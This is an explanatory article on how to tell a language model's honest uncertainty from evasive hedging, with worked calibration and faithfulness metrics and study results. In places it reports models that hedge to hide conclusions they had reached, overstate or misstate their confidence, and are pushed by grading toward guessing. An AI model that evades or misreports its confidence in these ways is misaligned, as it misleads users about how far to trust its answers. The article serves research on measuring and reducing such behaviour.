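# Calibrated Uncertainty and Evasive Hedging in Language Models: How to Tell Them Apart

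## What is the difference between being uncertain and avoiding commitment?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often hedge their answers with words or phrases that weaken commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". A hedge can be a warning that the answer may well be wrong, or a way to avoid answering the question. Developers want to keep the warnings and remove the evasions, but the two are often worded the same way.

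For some years the complaint was that models hedged too little. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions and found that only about 5% of answers contained a marker of doubt or confidence when the prompt did not ask for one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test by Columbia Journalism Review in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. A year later, the complaints were about both too little hedging and too much. In its *Model Release Notes* for March 2026, OpenAI promised that GPT-5.3 Instant would use both fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing".

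Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether an adult can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. The standard medical answer is yes, for most adults. Both chatbots reply, "It's hard to say. It may be fine, but it depends on the person." The person then asks each chatbot the same question twenty more times and insists on a yes or a no. The first answers yes eleven times and no nine times, while the second answers yes every time. The first chatbot's original reply reflected uncertainty, but the second's avoided committing to an answer it gave consistently when pressed.

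The same thing can happen with a contested question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. Two chatbots might both answer that thoughtful people disagree and that there are serious arguments on each side. When asked to weigh the arguments in an essay, the first reaches different conclusions in different runs, depending on which argument came first. The second reaches the same conclusion in every run, whatever the order, but goes back to "thoughtful people disagree" as soon as a user asks what it concludes.

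### Truth, confidence and decisiveness

To describe how these replies differ, we have to distinguish whether the claim is true, how confident the model is, and how decisive the wording is.

Whether a claim is true depends on the world. *Intrinsic confidence* is how strongly the model itself favours the claim. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers estimate it from repeated samples, like the twenty runs in the painkiller case, from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next fragments of text, or from activations, the numbers inside the network while it runs. *Decisiveness* is how likely a reader would think the claim is true, judging only from its wording. An answer with no marker of certainty or doubt counts as highly decisive. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, nearly 90% were ready to rely on a plain "The answer is...",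 about as many as relied on an explicit "I'm certain".

The table applies the three measures to the painkiller question. Intrinsic confidence is the share of twenty runs that agree with the reply. The decisiveness figures are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Is the claim true? | Intrinsic confidence | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, for most adults", from a model that answers yes in every run | Yes | 1.00 | 0.95 |
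| "It may be fine", from a model that answers yes in 11 runs of 20 | Yes | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| "It may be fine", from a model that answers yes in every run | Yes | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| "No, never", from a model that answers no in every run | No | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Most of the technical terms describe how two of these columns relate. Stated confidence is *calibrated* when it matches accuracy, so that claims made with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time, or P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence separates them no better than chance and 1 when it separates them perfectly. Measuring either calibration or discrimination requires an answer key.

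*Faithfulness* is agreement between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, whether or not the claim is true. The flat "No, never" is bad advice but faithful, because the model is as sure as it sounds. "It may be fine" is faithful if the model is unsure and unfaithful if it is sure. *Evasive hedging* is hedging, vagueness or changing the subject that avoids a commitment and does not reflect the model's intrinsic confidence. A model is not being evasive if it avoids a commitment because it isn't confident in any answer.

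### Good reasons for a hedge

A model can be uncertain because it hasn't learned a fact, or has learned it badly, even though someone else could look it up. The question can also be ambiguous. "When did she win it?" can't be answered until the asker explains who "she" is and what she won. In other cases the evidence itself is divided, and even a model that had absorbed every relevant study would be right to write "probably". Sometimes no fact settles the question, as with whether a hot dog is a sandwich. "I'm not sure" is then slightly inaccurate, because it suggests that an answer exists and the speaker doesn't know it.

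Statisticians make a related distinction between model uncertainty, which more training data can usually reduce, and data uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity and remains even with more data. Ulmer and colleagues warn that attempts to separate the two in practice are often unreliable.

What counts as a good reply also depends on the reason for the doubt. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 539 sets of three matched questions. The first question in each set has a single right answer, so any doubt comes from lack of knowledge, and a model in doubt should decline or look the answer up. The second has several right answers, any of which will do ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). The third is the first question with a key detail removed, so the model should ask what the user means. Three open models of 8 to 14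 billion parameters answered the questions, and GPT-5 served as the *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. None of the three models declined a single-answer question unprompted, although they got roughly a third of these wrong. When a question was ambiguous, they overwhelmingly picked one reading and answered it with apparent confidence.

Those models are small, so the rates provide little evidence about the largest systems of 2026. The Civil War question illustrates a more lasting problem. A model that has the right information will answer "Royalists" in some runs and "Parliamentarians" in others. Simply counting those answers would make its confidence look like 50%, and an unjustified hedge would then seem reasonable. Any estimate of intrinsic confidence has to account for questions that a well-informed model can answer in more than one way.

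### The forms evasion takes

Blanket caveats are the easiest form of evasion to spot. If a model adds "everyone is different, consult a professional" to its answer to the painkiller question, the caveat carries no information about that claim, because it is true of almost everything, including drinking water. Vagueness is harder to spot. "There can be some interaction between medicines in certain cases" looks like an answer, but no observation would show it to be wrong. A third form, common on contested questions, is to list the views without weighing them, even though the user asked which argument is better. A model can also change the subject, for example by explaining how to cut down on meat when asked whether eating it is wrong.

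Each of these forms can also be legitimate. A pharmacist's caveat may be the most important part of her answer, and a catalogue may be exactly what a student wants. The form is evasive when it hides a conclusion the model had reached.

Two ways of not answering belong in a different category. *Abstention* is openly declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". *Declared neutrality* is openly declining to take a side as a matter of policy, without claiming to be unsure. Both tell the user that no answer is coming, so the user can look elsewhere. If the second chatbot in the meat example had written "I don't give my own verdict on this", the complaint would have been that it was unhelpful. Both options can still be dishonest. For example, "I don't know" is a false claim if the model answers the question correctly in every run.

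### What linguists and psychologists add

George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" to linguistics in the early 1970s for expressions such as "sort of" that make a category fuzzier or sharper. Later work, much of it by Ken Hyland on academic prose, focused more on the speaker's commitment. Zhou and colleagues follow this tradition in dividing markers of commitment into weakeners ("perhaps") and strengtheners ("certainly").

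Hedges overlap with epistemic modality, the ways a language marks how certain a speaker is. In English these include adverbs like "probably", verbs like "believe" and auxiliaries like "may" and "must". *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) follows the linguist Kasper Boye in dividing epistemic meaning into evidence (where the information comes from) and commitment (how fully the speaker backs it). The distinction helps here because an evasive speaker can have good evidence and still withhold commitment.

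A hedge such as "it may be fine" can mislead even when it is literally true. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard explanation in his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation". Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker will be as informative as the conversation requires and will not claim more than the evidence supports. In Grice's example, a man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and hears, "Somewhere in the South of France." He concludes that the speaker does not know which town, because a helpful speaker who knew would have named it. A hedge likewise implies that the speaker could not honestly say more, and when the speaker could, that implication is false. Grice also allowed speakers to opt out openly, with something like "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed". This is close to declared neutrality and creates no false impression.

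People also hedge for reasons other than doubt or evasion. Ulmer and colleagues collect studies in which speakers hedge to be polite ("You might have misunderstood this paragraph") and hedge more when speaking to superiors or when the consequences are serious. Hedging also limits a speaker's accountability if the claim turns out to be wrong, which brings it close to evasion.

The fullest account of evasion among people is *Equivocal Communication* (1990), by the psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues. It argues that people equivocate because they are in a situation where every direct answer has bad consequences. For example, if a friend gives a poor talk and asks how it went, "badly" would hurt him and "well" would be a lie, so you might say "You must be glad it's over". Bavelas's group scored such replies on how clear the content is, whether the speaker gives their own opinion, whether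 the reply addresses the person who asked, and whether it answers the question. Three of these scales closely match the forms of evasion in chatbots. Vagueness makes the content unclear, a list of other people's views leaves out the speaker's own opinion, and a change of subject leaves the question unanswered.

Training can penalise a language model for both a blunt yes and a blunt no to the same question. That would put the model in a similar position to a person who evades a question to protect a friendship, though without the feelings. If this is right, evasion should be most common on questions where both direct answers are penalised and should decrease when the penalty is removed, whereas hedging caused by ignorance would not follow this pattern.

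### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, defines "epistemic cowardice" as "giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" and counts it as a violation of honesty norms. Anthropic also asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. The first request concerns calibration and the second faithfulness, although both appear under the word "calibrated". Among the forms of deception Claude should avoid, Anthropic names misleading implicature, the linguists' term for the kind of false impression that Grice's theory explains.

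Under the same document, Claude may decline to share its opinions and remain honest, and by default Anthropic wants "professional reticence" about its personal views on hot-button issues such as abortion. When Claude declines a task, it need not give its reasons, but it should be open about the fact that it is not helping. The distinction is therefore between open and disguised refusal, and some cases are hard to classify. If someone asks whether they could have prevented a pet's death, and they could have, Anthropic suggests that Claude might point out that hindsight creates clarity that was missing at the time. That reply is kind and true, but it also gently changes the subject, and the constitution elsewhere names selective emphasis as a possible means of deception.

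OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" among the guideline-level defaults of the February 2025 version, one step below "Do not lie", which is a user-level default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains that only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, whereas context alone can override a guideline. A request for a one-word answer might therefore be enough to make a model omit a hedge, in which case readers could not judge the model's confidence from the omission. An update of August 18, 2026 added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

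In the first public version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible for a model that hedges only when in doubt, but it also lets a model that hedges everything always avoid the worst outcome by giving up only the best one.

These texts state aims, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target without claiming that current models already meet it. Anthropic's definition is also hard to apply, because "deliberately" and "to avoid controversy" describe a motive, which a transcript does not show. A mismatch between a model's wording and its confidence is easier to establish, and may exist without anything like a motive, for instance when training has made a caveat habitual.

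### Why the wording cannot settle it

Words that express doubt are too vague to show whether a model is uncertain or avoiding commitment. Ulmer and colleagues report studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of about 42%. A model that gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and one that gives it 85% could both write "it's possible" without misusing the word.

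A model may also pick the wrong word because it has a poor command of the language. Li and colleagues tested eight open models on short stories in which, for example, a toy is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out one box, the toy "may" be in either of the others; if it rules out two, the toy "has to" be in the last. The models had to choose between two options. The best of the larger models, with about 70 billion parameters, chose correctly 95.3% of the time, while the smaller ones scored between 51.2% and 72.3%. All eight did worse when the right answer was "may" than when it was "has to". A small model's badly chosen word therefore need not reflect confidence or evasion, though the larger models' better scores suggest that this explanation becomes less likely as models improve.

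A specific reason for doubt is at most a hint that a model is uncertain rather than evasive. Someone who is honestly uncertain can usually name what they don't know ("I don't know whether you have kidney disease"), while an evasive reply tends to stay general. But a model that has learned from millions of human hedges can produce a specific-sounding reason as easily as a vague one.

A test therefore has to compare the hedge with something outside the sentence. It could use the answer key, or it could use the model's intrinsic confidence and measure the gap with a faithfulness score. It could look at what the model does when a user presses it or when it must act. A *carry-forward test* checks whether the model uses a conclusion it has just reached as a premise in the next step of an argument. A test could also look at the training that produced the hedge.

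In Schwarz (2026), expert auditors reviewed the work of a forecasting agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. They found instances where it derived the right answer, wrote out the mathematics, cited the correct precedent, and then assigned a probability inconsistent with its own analysis. A reader who saw only the probability would have taken it for ordinary caution. The written analysis shows that the probability did not follow from the reasoning, but it does not show why. A careless last step would produce the same mismatch as a reluctance to commit.

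## Can a calibration score tell the two apart?

One way to test a model's hedges is to check its answers against an answer key. If its doubts are well placed, the answers it hedges should be wrong more often than the ones it states flatly. But expected calibration error, one of the most common scores for measuring this, can be perfect for a model that hedges every answer equally.

All of these scores need a number between 0 and 1 for each answer. The model can give the number itself ("I'm 70% sure"), or a human rater or an LLM judge can convert the model's hedging words into a number.

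### How the scores work

To compute *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten. For each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% on another 50, of which 30 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.05.

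The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. Each answer has an outcome of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A claim made at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because uninformative forecasts can also bring it down to zero.

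In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts when answers with the same stated confidence are grouped together:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the accuracy over all answers. It is high when groups with different confidence levels also differ widely in accuracy. Uncertainty is overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect it.

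AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. A right and a wrong answer with the same confidence count as half a correctly ordered pair. A model that gives 51% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, although its calibration is very poor.

### A model that hedges everything

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% confidence to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% to the other 40, of which 13 are right.

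| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.094 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.116 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, since each percentage matches the share of right answers given at that percentage. For Model A, every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 of them, and 522 are ties, each counted as half, so the AUROC is (1,539 + 261) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.86.

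The difference matters to anyone checking the answers. A user who checks Model B's 40 doubtful answers will find 27 of its 30 errors. If the user checks 40 of Model A's answers instead, they will find about 12 errors, because nothing in the answers helps them choose which ones to check.

Model B also has the better Brier score, but a good Brier score can't rule out uniform hedging. If Model A were right 90 times and said "90%" throughout, its Brier score would be 0.09, better than Model B's, but its AUROC would still be 0.5. Detecting uniform hedging requires measuring discrimination, with either AUROC or resolution.

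An estimator can score well even on discrimination without assessing the answers themselves. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. An estimator that always gave 50% confidence had an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Another was given each question's difficulty but ignored the answer it was supposed to assess, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Similarly, a model that attaches a caveat to every medical question and to no geography question could score well if it makes more mistakes in medicine, even though its caveats wouldn't indicate whether a particular medical answer was sound.

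The problem with ECE also shows up in real models. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20 open models on science and mathematics questions. It found that models trained to follow instructions tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, so their confidence clusters near 100%. When that happens, ECE mostly reflects how hard the test is. A model that always reports 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.35 on a test where it gets 60% right and 0 on one where it gets 95% right, though on both tests its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. In one comparison from the results, confidence rose with correctness in one case and had no meaningful relation to it in the other, yet the second case had the lower ECE. The second case's AUROC was only slightly lower, so AUROC would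 not have given much warning either. Müller and colleagues recommend using ECE only alongside other measures and a plot of accuracy against confidence.

An AUROC of 0.5 shows that Model A's hedges are uninformative, but not that they are evasive. Model A may be unable to tell which 30 answers are wrong, in which case "70%" is an honest answer. Or it may be able to tell fairly well and still answer "70%". Every score in the table would be the same in both cases, because the scores compare the model's stated confidence with the truth, not with its intrinsic confidence. Most contested questions have no answer key, so the scores can't be computed for them.

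### Hedges in ordinary answers

Users rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they see whatever hedges it happens to include. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how informative those hedges are. In May 2026 they put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" but didn't ask them to express confidence. Each question had a complete version and one missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

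Two raters coded each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally" or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely"). The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Hedging therefore did indicate a higher risk of error, but three quarters of the wrong answers were not hedged, and the AUROC was only 0.56.

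The AUROC is low partly because the models rarely hedged. When a signal has two levels, hedged or not, AUROC equals (1 + share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) ÷ 2. With the figures above, this gives about 0.57, close to the result for the three-level code. If the models had hedged the same share of wrong answers and no right ones, the AUROC would still have been only 0.62. A much higher AUROC would have required them to hedge far more of their wrong answers.

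The models often failed to hedge when a question was incomplete. In about a third of cases, they asked for the missing detail or declined to answer. Otherwise they guessed what the user meant, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They mentioned the missing context or their assumption in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

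The exact figures warrant caution. When the raters first coded hedges, they agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect). They agreed completely after rereading the definitions and recoding the answers, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on what the rule counts as a hedge. Counting "likely" as qualified also leaves some weak hedges out of the total. Asking for concise answers and using the lowest available reasoning settings may well have reduced hedging too.

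### Prompted hedges and stated percentages

Hedging language had done better in an earlier comparison. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They compared three sources of confidence: the probabilities the model gave to its own words, a number the model stated, and the hedging language in its response, which an LLM judge converted into a score. Hedging language beat both alternatives on ECE and AUROC.

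This is compatible with the weak result for unprompted hedges. Tao and colleagues asked the models to express uncertainty in words as well as numbers and to reason briefly before answering, so their finding shows that hedges can be informative when a prompt asks for them. Sadi and colleagues measured hedges that models produced unprompted. The scoring also differed, since the judge could place each response on a scale, while the human raters used three levels and put most answers in the middle one.

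The models and tasks also differed. Tao and colleagues included large commercial systems and found that models judged their own reliability better on reasoning questions than on questions that depend on stored knowledge. Many of the questions in *Wrong with Confidence* depend mainly on stored knowledge. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time between the two designs, so it isn't clear which matters most, though the prompt seems the most likely explanation.

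Stated percentages are also a weak baseline to beat. When Müller and colleagues asked models for a percentage, most of them repeatedly gave a few high values, and in the instruction-tuned models those values had no meaningful relation to accuracy. Models trained to reason at length did somewhat better. The most reliable measure was how often the same answer came up across ten samples.

The judge may also account for some of the apparent skill in hedging. Tao and colleagues noticed that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of uncertainty, and that the judge tended to score such responses as highly uncertain. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the scores raised the small models' AUROC even though the models had not identified which answers were likely to be wrong.

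### Why grading favours guessing

Hedges and "I don't know" can be useful to readers, but models use them sparingly, partly because most tests give no credit for them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses an LLM judge, but its grading instructions may still lead the judge to rank an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a falsehood.

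Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, which favours models that always answer. Human raters who prefer confident text add to this bias.

Right-or-wrong grading explains a shortage of abstentions better than a shortage of hedges. A grader that checks only the answer gives "probably Canberra" and "Canberra" the same mark, but an evasive reply that never names a city gets zero, just as a wrong answer does. Such grading gives a model no reason to evade factual questions, so when evasion does occur, the incentive must come from somewhere else.

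Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and penalising errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). The break-even point equals t when the penalty L is t ÷ (1 − t). A threshold of 50% therefore needs a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9.

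The next table applies this rule to Models A and B, assuming that each answers only when its stated confidence is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Model A's points | Model B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Under ordinary grading, shown in the top row, the two models score the same. Once errors are penalized, uniform confidence puts Model A at a disadvantage, because it has to answer either every question or none. At a threshold of 75% it declines all 100 questions, including the 70 it would have got right.

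Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four commercial models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the rule told models never to abstain, so the safeguard selected the better of the two answers instead.

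The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. Like most work on abstention, the experiment is also limited by treating every response as right, wrong or declined, which leaves no separate category for an answer like "I'd guess 1853". Users also seldom tell a chatbot how sure it has to be.

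### How often frontier models decline

How often each model was right, wrong or silent can be calculated from the published scores. A model's score with a penalty of 1 is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, so subtracting that score from its accuracy gives its error rate. The figures below are for the original questions, without a stated rule or the safeguard, and are subject to rounding. The last column gives accuracy when the model was instructed to make its best guess.

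| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy and by far the most abstentions. The last column shows that it got about 9 more questions right per 100 when told to guess. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on roughly 27% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with about 55% of those it had chosen to answer. So it mostly declined questions it was likely to get wrong, which suggests real doubt, although it could have answered about a quarter of them correctly.

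Those four models date from 2025. For models released in 2026, the website Live in the Future reports results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include abstentions and partial answers. The reported rates are 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's reported accuracy is 57%, so it would have answered about 37% of all questions wrong and abstained or answered partially on about 6%.

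These second-hand numbers need caution. The site reports 1.51 false answers from GPT-5.5 for each right one, but it divides percentages with different bases, and the true ratio is about 0.65. It also lists an accuracy of about 57% for both of the other models, apparently copied by mistake from their score on a separate index. Their hallucination rates suggest that leading models still differ widely in how readily they decline to answer, but a full breakdown for those two would be guesswork.

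### Rewarding accurate confidence in training

A scoring rule can also serve as a training signal. Models that reason at length usually learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards each right answer with 1 point and each wrong answer with 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q along with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

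reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, so for any given answer the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. The first term grows with p, so the rule also favors the answer most likely to be right. Model A would average 0.49 under this rule and Model B 0.58.

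Not every proper scoring rule would work here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. Training could then push a model to give wrong answers and accurately report that it has no confidence in them. The Brier penalty avoids this because the expected reward for an answer with an honestly stated probability p of being right is p², which is never below 0.

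Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The results below compare RLCR with ordinary training on HotpotQA and on six tests not used in training.

| | Ordinary training | RLCR |
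|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Brier score, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE, six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other tests | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's HotpotQA results are what it would score by claiming to be 100% sure of every answer. The fall in ECE to 0.03 is weak evidence of progress, since a model that said "62%" every time would have an ECE at least as low, with a Brier score of about 0.24. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, because stating the same confidence for every answer could not produce it. Merely prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty barely helped, lowering its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

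*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, says calibration error fell by "up to 90 percent" on familiar and new tasks alike. That is about right for HotpotQA, but on the six other tests the error fell by just over half on average, and the remaining ECE of 0.21 is still large. The experiment trained a small model to state percentages, so it doesn't show that the same reward would improve the hedging words in a chatbot's ordinary prose.

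Damani and colleagues ran a comparison that bears directly on evasion. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of the model with ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.50, while the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. The model's output probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but its stated confidence reflected none of it.

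## Does the wording match the model's own confidence?

Researchers can compare a model's wording with its own confidence, claim by claim, without an answer key. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the score that most later studies use. This score detects some mismatches that calibration scores miss, but a model can still score well by hedging everything, declining to answer or being vague.

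### How the faithfulness score works

An LLM judge splits the response into claims. For example, a reply that calls Barack Obama a politician and adds "I think he was born in 1961" contains one unhedged claim and one hedged claim. The judge then scores the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1, so the result depends on how well the judge interprets hedges.

To estimate the model's confidence, researchers ask it the same question 20 more times. The judge counts how many of the new answers contradict the original claim:

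confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ 20)

The faithfulness of the response is one minus the average gap across its claims:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but 6 of its 20 further answers name Sydney. Its confidence in Canberra is then 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7. The table scores three ways of wording the answer, using invented decisiveness values.

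| Reply | Decisiveness | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably Canberra" | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "Canberra" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "I can't really say, maybe Canberra" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Counting contradictions works better than counting identical answers. "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" are different answers to the question of where Obama was born, but they don't conflict. In principle, counting contradictions also handles the Civil War question, since "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" can both be right.

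The score ignores the direction of the gap between a claim's wording and the model's confidence, so it treats too much hedging and too little hedging alike. Only too much hedging can be evasive, so a low score is not evidence of evasion until someone checks whether the wording is less decisive than the model's confidence warrants.

### What the first tests found

To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten confidence bins, average the scores within each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. They call the result *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. A simple average over all the questions would mostly reflect how confident the model was. For example, a model that never hedges would average 0.9 on easy questions where its mean confidence is 0.9. Under cMFG, a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

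They tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now superseded, on two sets of factual questions. PopQA asks about people and works that are often obscure, and Natural Questions contains real search queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. Prompting the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra achieved on PopQA. Adding worked examples to that prompt lowered Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53.

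With the ordinary prompt, the models therefore overstated their confidence rather than evading. With the hedging prompts, they sometimes hedged answers they gave consistently and still stated some doubtful answers without hedging. In the two best-scoring combinations of model and prompt that Yona and colleagues plotted, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated.

### A model can score 0.75 by hedging everything

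Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for wording that has nothing to do with confidence. That is right for a model that always sounds certain, but a model that words every claim at a decisiveness of 0.5 does much better. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its distance from 0.5 averages 0.25, so the score is 0.75. In general, a fixed decisiveness d scores

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) ÷ 2

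Putting "probably" (0.7) in front of every claim would score 0.71. Both figures are inferred from the definition, not measured in the 2024 experiments, and both are higher than any score in those experiments. Random wording scores 0.5 if it is a coin flip between complete certainty and complete doubt, but about 0.67 if any level of decisiveness can be chosen.

Conditioning on confidence keeps a model from scoring well by always sounding certain, but it doesn't stop uniform hedging. This is the same problem as with Model A, which was perfectly calibrated because it gave "70%" every time.

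Later work has largely kept the 0.5 baseline. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe 0.5 in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* as the worst case, the score for wording that is uncorrelated with confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* that the metrics do not penalise repeated hedges. This is closer to the problem, but they worry that training would make the prose monotonous, not that the score could mislead.

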